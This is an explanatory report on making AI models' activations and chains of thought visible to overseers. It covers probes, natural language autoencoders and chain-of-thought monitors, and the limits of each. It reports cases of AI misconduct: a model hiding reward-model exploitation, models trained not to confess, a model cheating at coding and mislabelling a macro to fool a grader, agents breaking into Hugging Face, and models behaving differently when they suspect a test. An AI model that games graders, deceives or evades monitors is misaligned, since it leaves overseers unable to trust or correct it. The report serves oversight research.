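# Trade-offs of Exposing an AI Model's Internal States to Human Oversight

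## What are a model's internal states, and who asks to see them?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Anyone can check a model by comparing its input with its output, as a customer does. Its internal states are what it produces in between: the long lists of numbers it computes and, in many recent models, the reasoning it writes out at length before answering. An overseer is anyone entitled to check and correct the model, from the developer's engineers to a judge. Overseers who can read internal states may find faults that don't show in the answers.

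### One request, from question to answer

When a user asks a language model "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?", software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer updates every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The list that one layer computes for one token is called an activation. If each list holds d numbers and the request has n tokens, each layer's activations form an n × d grid. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

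Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed this question through one of the developer's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found a pattern in the activations that represented Dallas being in Texas, and then a separate one for Austin being the capital of Texas. The model answered "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone who saw only those two could not have known whether the model took these two steps or repeated a memorised reply. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with a California one, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This result matters more than the first finding because it shows that the model was using the pattern to reach its answer.

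On a harder question, a reasoning model (one trained to reason in text before answering) writes a chain of thought, or CoT. The same layers produce this text, token by token, and the model takes each token back in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this loop is useful to an overseer. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only upward through the layers while the model computes a token. It can return to an early layer only through a token the model has written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought at some point, and by default people can read it.

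How much of a model's reasoning passes through its chain of thought depends on the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do far more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

The phrase "internal states" covers both a model's activations, which are the computation itself, and its chain of thought, which is text the model writes. The chain of thought is internal only in the sense that users may not see it, because developers often hide it or show a summary. Text from a model about its own workings can also be wrong. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but its activations showed two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining the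 last digit.

### What an overseer can reach, and with what tools

Strictly, black-box access means that an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the activations, the weights (the numbers set by training) and the gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each number changed slightly. Grey-box access is anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with black-box and white-box access. With black-box access, they can run test questions and try to trick the model by trial and error. White-box access also lets them use gradients to search for tricks, change activations directly, and train the model a little further to check for dormant harmful abilities.

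Under structured access, an overseer runs approved analyses through a controlled interface without receiving the model's weights. The most permissive form, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, lets an auditor run any process on the model except one that copies its weights.

The chain of thought is hard to place in this scheme. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it under black-box access, which is defensible, since reading it requires no access to weights or activations. But an evaluator who reads the reasoning has more information than a customer who sees only the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four things an overseer might see, ordered from closest to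 the computation to furthest from it: activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away can lose information. A summary, for example, may omit the hedging and backtracking that a reader would need to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

Three tools for reading internal states recur in the literature.

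- An activation probe returns a score for one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation x_j by a learned list of weights w and averages over the tokens, so that the score is (1/n) Σ w·x_j, and software then checks the score against a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that informed the probes Google now runs on its public Gemini models.
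- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) returns a passage of text describing one activation, and a second model tests the passage by trying to rebuild the activation from it.
- A CoT monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the chain of thought and returns a flag if something in it looks suspicious.

A probe can only test for what its builders had in mind. The text an NLA produces may describe something nobody thought to look for, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this text sometimes includes details that were never in the input. These fluent but false statements are called confabulations.

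### Who asks, and what for

People with quite different jobs want to see these states.

- The developer's staff already have white-box access. They use it to watch a model at work, to find out why it misbehaves and to retrain it.
- External evaluators, such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, test whether a model is as safe as its developer claims. Charnock and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can help them tell a model that cannot do a dangerous task from one that is refusing or underperforming. These evaluators usually get black-box access and little time; the two just named had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
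- A regulator wants to know whether the developer is following the rules and, after an accident, what went wrong.
- A court has to decide who pays for harm. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that European liability rules may require a company to disclose evidence so that a claimant can argue the case.
- A user may want to check an answer or contest a decision, and in some places, the European Union among them, someone harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation.
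- The public, including investors and insurers, wants grounds for trusting the model or avoiding it.

Public access is the most disputed of these. Korbak and colleagues accept that users who could see chains of thought might spot and report problems. But they expect that publication would push developers, for legal and reputational reasons, to train the text to look safe, which could ruin it as evidence. For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* declines to recommend publication. The Forum is an industry body and has other reasons to prefer that answer, though this does not affect whether the argument is sound. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which independent auditors see the confidential material and publish only their conclusions.

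The information an overseer needs from a model's internal states depends on whether the overseer wants to stop an action, fix the model or assign responsibility.

To stop an action, a monitor must judge it before it is complete, but the judgment can be crude. Once the monitor raises a flag, the developer can block the output, replace it with something safer or send it for closer review. Korbak and colleagues observe that even frequent false alarms are tolerable where the model can easily try again. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its CoT monitoring would probably have caught them had it been running. That claim deserves some caution because it is OpenAI's estimate of how its own safeguard would have performed.

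Developers can take weeks to fix a model, so a reading of its internal states only needs to be good enough to suggest where to look. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The text from the natural language autoencoder (NLA) repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. Staff followed this lead to the training data and found faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

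Assigning responsibility is the most demanding use, because it concerns one past event and somebody may lose a great deal if the reading of that event is wrong. Casper and colleagues quote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard for an accurate explanation, which is that it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". The people who would apply that standard tend to have the least evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes typical cases in which the model's owner investigates with white-box access and a business that deploys the model has its logs, prompts and records of tool use. In these cases, a regulator who arrives afterwards has inputs and outputs and needs the owner's cooperation for anything deeper, so the party that may be at fault controls much of the evidence.

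### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness and monitorability are distinct but easily confused properties of a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues require both that the activations encode what the text says and that this encoding contribute to the output. Monitorability is how well an overseer can infer the relevant properties of a model's behaviour from what they can observe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that it depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a better monitor can infer more from the same text.

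A chain of thought can be monitorable without being very faithful. Suppose it leaves out half of what drove a decision to cheat on a coding test but includes the words "Let's hack", a phrase that Korbak and colleagues quote from real cases. That is enough for a monitor looking for cheating. Li and colleagues tested a case that comes close. They gave a model factual questions with hints that appealed to authority, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not. Seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the text remained unknown. But a simple rule that checked only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, which weakens the example because the chain of thought may have added nothing.

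The same researchers also looked for the reverse, reasoning that matches the computation but that a monitor still can't evaluate correctly. They had the model DeepSeek-14B examine computer code for security holes. When they suppressed the component of its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random components. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning step influenced the verdict, though the result is borderline (p = 0.051) and the researchers do not claim to have proved faithfulness. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time.

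In one of these cases, DeepSeek-14B had claimed that null characters hidden inside text would make a program write past the end of its memory buffer. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop reading at the same null character. The error doesn't show that the text was unfaithful, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning. Human graders with the same materials agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), so this jury seems at least partly at fault, and a stronger monitor might do better.

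An overseer who wants to stop an action needs only monitorability. A finding of responsibility based on what the model "was thinking" requires faithfulness, which is much harder to establish. An engineer fixing a model can use a doubtful reading if there is an independent way to check it.

### What looking inside costs

Access to internal states has four main drawbacks. A report that a person can read captures only a little of what caused a decision. Reading the states takes time and computation, which may delay the model's answer or action. Adversaries can use what is disclosed to copy the model or get around its safeguards. Finally, a record of what the developer saw can become evidence against it in court.

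## What can overseers correct with internal access that outputs alone would hide?

Internal access is worth its drawbacks only when it leads to corrections that overseers could not have made from outputs alone. The best-documented possible example involves early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language.

### From a Russian answer to faulty training data

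The investigation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, went roughly like this:

1. Staff noticed the replies in the wrong language. Anyone could see the fault in the outputs, but not its cause.
2. They ran the NLA over a conversation in which the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. References to Russian turned up in the NLA text at tokens before the word "vodka", so that word could not have prompted them.
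3. They changed "vodka" to "champagne" and ran the prompt again. The model still answered in Russian.
4. They took five conversations, with switches into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages named in the NLA text. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote a word of it. Other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just scattering language names about.
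5. They guessed that the training data contained translated prompts with untranslated responses.
6. They later found examples of this kind.

The guess in step 5 would explain why the activations contained an estimate of the user's native language. If a model trains on English prompts with Russian answers, it can predict those answers better by picking up faint signs that a Russian speaker wrote the original. It may then do the same with real users who write that way.

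The published account does not report a full correction. Anthropic's summary says this data "caused" the switching, but the paper claims only that the data matched the hypothesis. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and then count its foreign-language replies, but the paper reports neither step.

It is also unclear how much the NLA was needed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour in each of the NLA paper's four debugging examples, leaving out the cause, and found that Claude Opus could guess every cause, including the untranslated responses. People who already know a cause may let hints of it slip into the description, so this test probably overstates how well Opus can guess. Still, the objection has some force, because step 3 required only the ability to edit a prompt, and step 6 required the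 training data, which neither outputs nor activations supply. The NLA added a reason to look for one kind of bad data before others. That may have saved a good deal of time, though nobody has measured how much.

### A planted motive

To measure whether a tool helps, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. One way to get them is an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and an auditor tries to find it.

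Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the automated graders that score a model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them, not just identify an individual bias such as the chocolate preference.

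Anthropic reports that, without access to the data that had planted the motive, auditors with NLAs won between 12% and 15% of the time, while those without NLAs won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, ran the NLA over the reply and found text describing the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases". The NLA's own training data contained none of the Oxford documents, but the researchers had started the NLA from a copy of the misbehaving model, so the knowledge was already in its weights.

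This is a real improvement, but from a low base, and at least 85% of these audits still failed. The researchers also read the model at a layer where earlier work had found a pattern for reward-model bias. When they trained an NLA on a later layer, its text often mentioned individual biases but not the reward models that connected them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When the auditor could search the documents used in the first stage of training, a plain text search did well and the NLA added nothing.

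Researchers can use a toy model like this one to show that a tool can recover a hidden motive, and to compare tools fairly, because they know the right answer. They can't use it to show that a motive that arose by accident in ordinary training would leave the same traces, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would.

Which tools work best depends heavily on how the fault was trained into the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. Their automated auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box ones, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor, such as passages for the target to continue. These raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools raised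 average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. The benchmark came out before NLAs and did not test them. But the Haiku model in the auditing game also learned its secret from documents, and models trained that way were easier targets in *AuditBench*.

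The other reason comes from a study of faults that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of odd behaviours from open models responding to real users' prompts. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 tries, so the original names were misleading it. They then asked AI predictors whether a given edit to a prompt would change a given behaviour. Predictors that could use NLAs or one of two other tools for reading activations, along with the transcript, did no better than those that saw only the transcript.

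The paper's explanation is that a planted quirk tends to show up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, like reward models in a conversation about omelettes. The cause of a natural fault, by contrast, is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. The tools nearly always picked up both that feature and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The NLA text stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on NLAs, so this is not a hostile test. It is limited, as the paper acknowledges, because an overseer could explain every behaviour in it by editing the prompt and trying again, and overseers most want internal access when they can't run such an experiment.

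### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are one such case. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Some models write in their chain of thought that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic wanted to know how often this suspicion appeared in the activations but not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, produced an NLA text for each, and had an automated grader check whether any of the 50 described the situation as a test. One was enough to mark the whole transcript as aware. Anthropic reports the following rates:

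| Setting | Transcripts marked as aware |
|---|---|
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real claude.ai use by people who had opted in to training | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the suspicion never appeared in the model's own text. The NLA rate was above 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model's text contained no sign of the suspicion.

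The one-in-50 rule makes these percentages hard to interpret on their own. If the NLA and grader together wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as aware by accident (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The low rate on real use suggests that the error rate is well below that, so the gap between tests and real use is much better evidence than either figure alone. The rule can also miss signs of awareness. In a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens were rarely near that passage.

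Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the NLA rate can't be checked against ground truth. The researchers instead changed things that ought to affect that belief and checked whether the rate changed as expected. It was higher on tests than on real use. It rose when they added a pattern for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

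*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says these checks show only that "some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment". That state need not be a suspicion of being tested, since some of the NLA texts on SWE-bench simply named the benchmark's format. The checks also don't show that the state changed what the model did. Single readings deserve particular caution because NLA text can contain confabulations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a small test in which one released NLA favoured a true account over a rival with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, against 50% for chance. The checks are mainly useful to overseers for comparing tests. A test with a high rate is a poor basis for trusting a model, and its designers should make it more realistic.

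Questions with known answers provide firmer evidence that activations can hold information a model fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. They worded each question 32 ways, and for almost every wording Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the document alone. An overseer with access to a more capable model may therefore not need to look inside the weaker one, but this isn't an option when the model under examination is the most capable one available.

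Internal readings can also provide evidence of motive when the misconduct itself is visible in the output. During checks on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a case where the model was told not to use macros in a script but used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. A careful reader of the script could catch both the macro and the false label. Only the NLA text indicated that the label was meant to mislead whoever graded the work; this motive was not stated in the script or the model's written reasoning. If that reading is right, staff would need to examine how training rewards the model, as well as how well it understands instructions about macros.

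### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

The chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and the evidence that it helps is broader. In December 2025, OpenAI published a comparison between monitors that read a model's chain of thought and monitors that see only its actions and final output. It used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
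- In a process test, a problem has only a few valid solutions, such as a piece of mathematics that needs certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

A good score requires a monitor to catch misbehaviour without accusing everyone. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, gives the measure for outcome tests as the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of bad cases flagged) and specificity (the share of good cases cleared):

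g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

A monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores 0. One that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores about 0.85. Process tests use sensitivity alone.

OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought was "substantially more effective" than monitoring only its actions and answers in almost every setting, though its announcement gives no single figure for the difference. In tests on OpenAI's o4-mini, giving the monitor more time to reason, which takes more computing power, also helped more when it could see the model's chain of thought than when it could see only actions and answers.

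In another OpenAI experiment, researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped monitors that read the chain of thought behind the reply more than monitors that saw only the reply. The models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user, a fairly direct case of an internal state showing something that the output hides.

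Part of the overall gap comes from the choice of task. An intervention test measures whether a monitor can tell why an answer changed, and a monitor that sees only the letter "B" has almost no evidence to use. Overseers do want to know why answers change, but the result shouldn't be read as a general rate of catching misconduct. When the answer itself reveals the misconduct, the advantage can vanish. Li and colleagues, for example, found that a simple rule applied to the final answer matched their CoT monitor. Reading the reasoning also failed on Scruples, a test of whether models bend their moral judgments to please the user, where OpenAI found very low monitorability. The models tested were also from 2025. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without writing its reasoning down, so the advantage may be smaller now.

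### Unsafe actions that look the same from outside

AI agents, which act by calling software tools, add another problem because the same action can be safe or unsafe depending on context. Paying an invoice is fine if the user asked for payment, but not if the user only asked for a review. Developers often rely on separate guard models, which read a transcript and label it safe or unsafe.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested three open guard models on 180 matched pairs of transcripts. Within each pair, every message and the final action were identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent called differed. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. In the safe version, the tool's description names its two inputs "username" and "password" and explains each. In the unsafe version, it names them "u" and "p" and explains neither,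 so nothing shows which input is meant for a secret.

The researchers first checked how often each guard's output gave the unsafe version the higher danger score. None of the three guards did better than chance. At each layer, the researchers then took the activation h at the last token of each transcript and averaged the difference between the unsafe and safe versions to get a direction v. They scored the transcripts in new pairs by how far each lay along v (v·h). At the best layer, this score ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. As a control, they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never used. In one of the general-purpose models, accuracy then fell to 54%, close to chance, so the score depended on whether the agent used the tool and not only on whether a description was sloppy.

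The guards' internal states therefore contained the relevant distinction, but their outputs did not reflect it. Overseers should be careful about what they conclude from this, for three reasons.

The activations come from the model reading the transcript, not from the agent being monitored, so an overseer with the agent's logs and any open model could use the method without access to the agent's internals. This supports building monitors that use internal states more than it supports exposing the internals of the monitored model.

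A model can also be trained to distinguish safe from unsafe transcripts in its output. Jiao and Anderson built a detector from internal states and tested it on six collections of agent transcripts. It scored 80.7 in its simplest form and 86.2 in its best on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure where 100 is perfect, while the strongest existing guard scored 62.3. But when they retrained the underlying model on the same examples to output "safe" or "unsafe", it reached about 84. Much of the gain over existing guards therefore seems to come from suitable training data.

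Finally, the detector works less well on collections it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on five of the collections and tested it on the sixth, the best version averaged 65.7, against 61.1 for the strongest guard. On the collection that supplied the matched pairs, its score fell from 86.5 to 48.3. The 98% shows that the information is present when researchers know which contrast to look for, but not that a monitor will recognise a new kind of unsafe action. The label "unsafe" is also somewhat theoretical, because nobody re-ran the agents to see whether the vague descriptions led to a leaked password.

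### Finding a fault is not fixing it

A reading that identifies a cause might seem to offer a quick repair: change the internal state and the behaviour should change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a harmless example. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA text at the end of that line indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the text so that it described a mouse instead, replacing "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". The NLA's second model turned both versions back into activations. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse, which they added to the model's activation at that one token:

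h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation, ‖h‖ is its size, and α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the NLA had found something the model was using. But the edit was a poor repair, because the steering worked only about half the time and some of the results were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". It removed the old plan more reliably than it installed a coherent new one. The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, matter more at another layer, or be partly lost in the conversion from text.

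In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for an odd number, while a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steering the model accordingly produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction did, with no garbled answers. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

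Even successful steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the fault returns when the steering stops. A lasting correction usually means changing the training data or the rewards and training again, which only the developer can do. An outside evaluator can report the fault, and a regulator can at most order the developer to fix it. The developer also has to choose what to train on, because penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning may teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the fault. Removing mistranslated examples from the training data avoids that risk.

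To confirm a repair, the developer has to check the model's outputs. For the language-switching fault, that would mean sending the retrained model many English prompts and counting the replies in other languages. A cleaner NLA reading would be supporting evidence, but it could not replace that count.

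## How much of the cause of a decision can a readable report carry?

The activations behind one decision can run to millions of numbers, so a page of a few hundred words can describe only a selection of them. A short report can still be useful if it includes the causes the overseer cares about.

### Counting the bits

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer computes a list of 8,192 numbers for each token, for a total of 655,360 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the list from a single layer takes up 131,072 bits.

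A report also consists of tokens, and each token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the output of their NLAs at about 500 tokens per activation. A report of that length can hold at most 500 × 17 ≈ 8,500 bits, about a fifteenth of one layer's list and less than a thousandth of the lists for all 80 layers. The real capacity is lower because most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, and a readable report can't use them.

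A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets another limit. Let X be some fact about the situation, such as the user's native language. Let H be the activation and Z a report that someone writes from H alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; H)

where I(X; Z) is the number of bits that Z provides about X. In words, rewriting the activation can't add information about X that the activation lacked. A report may contain more detail than that, but the extra detail is guesswork.

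The same inequality shows why these figures make the gap look worse than it is. A model computes its activations from its input by fixed rules, so they can't hold more information about the input than the input itself does. The question "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" is about 12 tokens long and carries at most 12 × 17 ≈ 200 bits. Llama's activations for it come to nearly 8 million numbers, but these are hugely redundant, because anyone with the weights could recompute them all from those 200 bits.

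| Item | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Storage for one token, all 80 layers | about 10.5 million bits |
| Storage for one token, one layer | about 131,000 bits |
| A 500-token report | about 8,500 bits |
| The Dallas question itself | about 200 bits |

By this measure, a report that only copied out the question could be complete, but it would be useless. The overseer already has the question and wants to know what the model did with it, such as whether it used Texas as an intermediate step. In information theory, anything that follows from the input counts as already known, however hard it is to work out, so a count of bits is a poor measure of how well a report explains a decision.

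Few of the things an activation encodes are relevant to any one decision. Many of them concern grammar, position and similar features. An overseer who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer needs only a yes or no, which takes one bit.

The limit does matter for long inputs. A 5,000-token conversation can hold about 85,000 bits, ten times what the report can, so the report has to leave some information out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this limit by training NLAs on passages longer than the report, so that an NLA can't succeed by quoting the whole passage. Its text does sometimes include whole sentences from the original.

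### How an NLA produces its text

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a passage z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces a list of numbers, AR(z), as its estimate of h. Training pushes the pair to make the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

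L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns this as an ordinary prediction task. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several passages for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write passages like those that led to the best reconstructions.

Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The paper's NLAs reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

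L does not require the passage to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers now first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, but it also means the reports take their style, and an unknown part of their content, from one model's guesses about another. The researchers acknowledge this bias but do not measure it.

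The two models might also have learned a private code, passing information through odd word choices that mean nothing to a human reader. If so, rewording the text should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French, and each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences did much more damage. Some loss was expected because both edits remove content. But a busy overseer would ask for exactly this kind of short, consistent summary, which carries noticeably less of the information needed for the reconstruction.

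An FVE of 0.7 means that the report accounts for 70% of the variance in the activations, not 70% of the causes of the decision. A part that varies little from one activation to the next can still determine the answer. A higher FVE also doesn't always mean a more useful report. Of the three Claude models in the paper, Opus 4.6 had the NLA with the lowest FVE, but its text did best on four of five tests of whether a reader could recover known facts from it. The researchers warn that the models differ too much for a clean comparison.

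The choice of layer can matter more than how well the NLA reads it. In the rabbit-and-mouse experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of pushing the original activation in that direction. The replacement did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Claude Haiku 3.5's when the NLA worked at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyming plan. With an unfamiliar model, nobody would know which layer that was.

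### Invented details

Anthropic gives an example of confabulation from the same couplet about a carrot. The NLA text quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. For another passage, about Korean historical records, the NLA text named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Both inventions fit the general subject. One plausible explanation is that the activation encodes something as broad as "light verse", and the verbaliser fills in a typical example because it has learned to write specific passages.

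To find out when to believe the NLA text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out its checkable claims and compare them with the original passages. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to test any single claim. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant throughout training, so longer training alone seems unlikely to reduce it.

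The researchers therefore read NLA text for its themes and give more weight to claims that recur. This is sensible, but it offers less protection than it may seem to. Their tests cover claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript, but not claims about what the model was considering, which overseers most want and can't look up. A systematic mistake would also recur, because neighbouring activations have a lot in common and the same verbaliser reads them all.

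One case from the checks on Opus 4.6 shows how much an investigator can learn from this practice. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA text, it had worked out 491 before the tool ran. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method confirmed that the model had calculated the answer early and relied on it more than on the tool's result, but did not establish whether the model intended to deceive.

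### Too much to read

Suppose an overseer wants NLA text for every token of a 5,000-token response, at one layer. If each text is 500 tokens long, that comes to 2.5 million tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading it all would take about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. Covering all 80 layers of a model like Llama would take 80 times as long.

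Sampling reduces the amount an overseer has to read. Fifty tokens, the number Anthropic used to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested, produce about 25,000 tokens of text, which a person can read in an hour and twenty minutes. But a sample can miss the passage that matters, as it did in the blackmail test. Having a language model search or summarise the text saves the most time, but adds another stage at which details can be lost or invented.

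Producing the text also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA over every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and infeasible to do so throughout a model's training. Activation probes need far less compute, so they are more likely to be used for constant monitoring, with NLAs reserved for cases that need closer examination.

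### What a model is able to put into words

NLAs use a separate model to describe activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead looked for the part of the activations that the model itself could put into words if asked. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation shifts when each input shifts slightly. For every layer ℓ, the researchers computed

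J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

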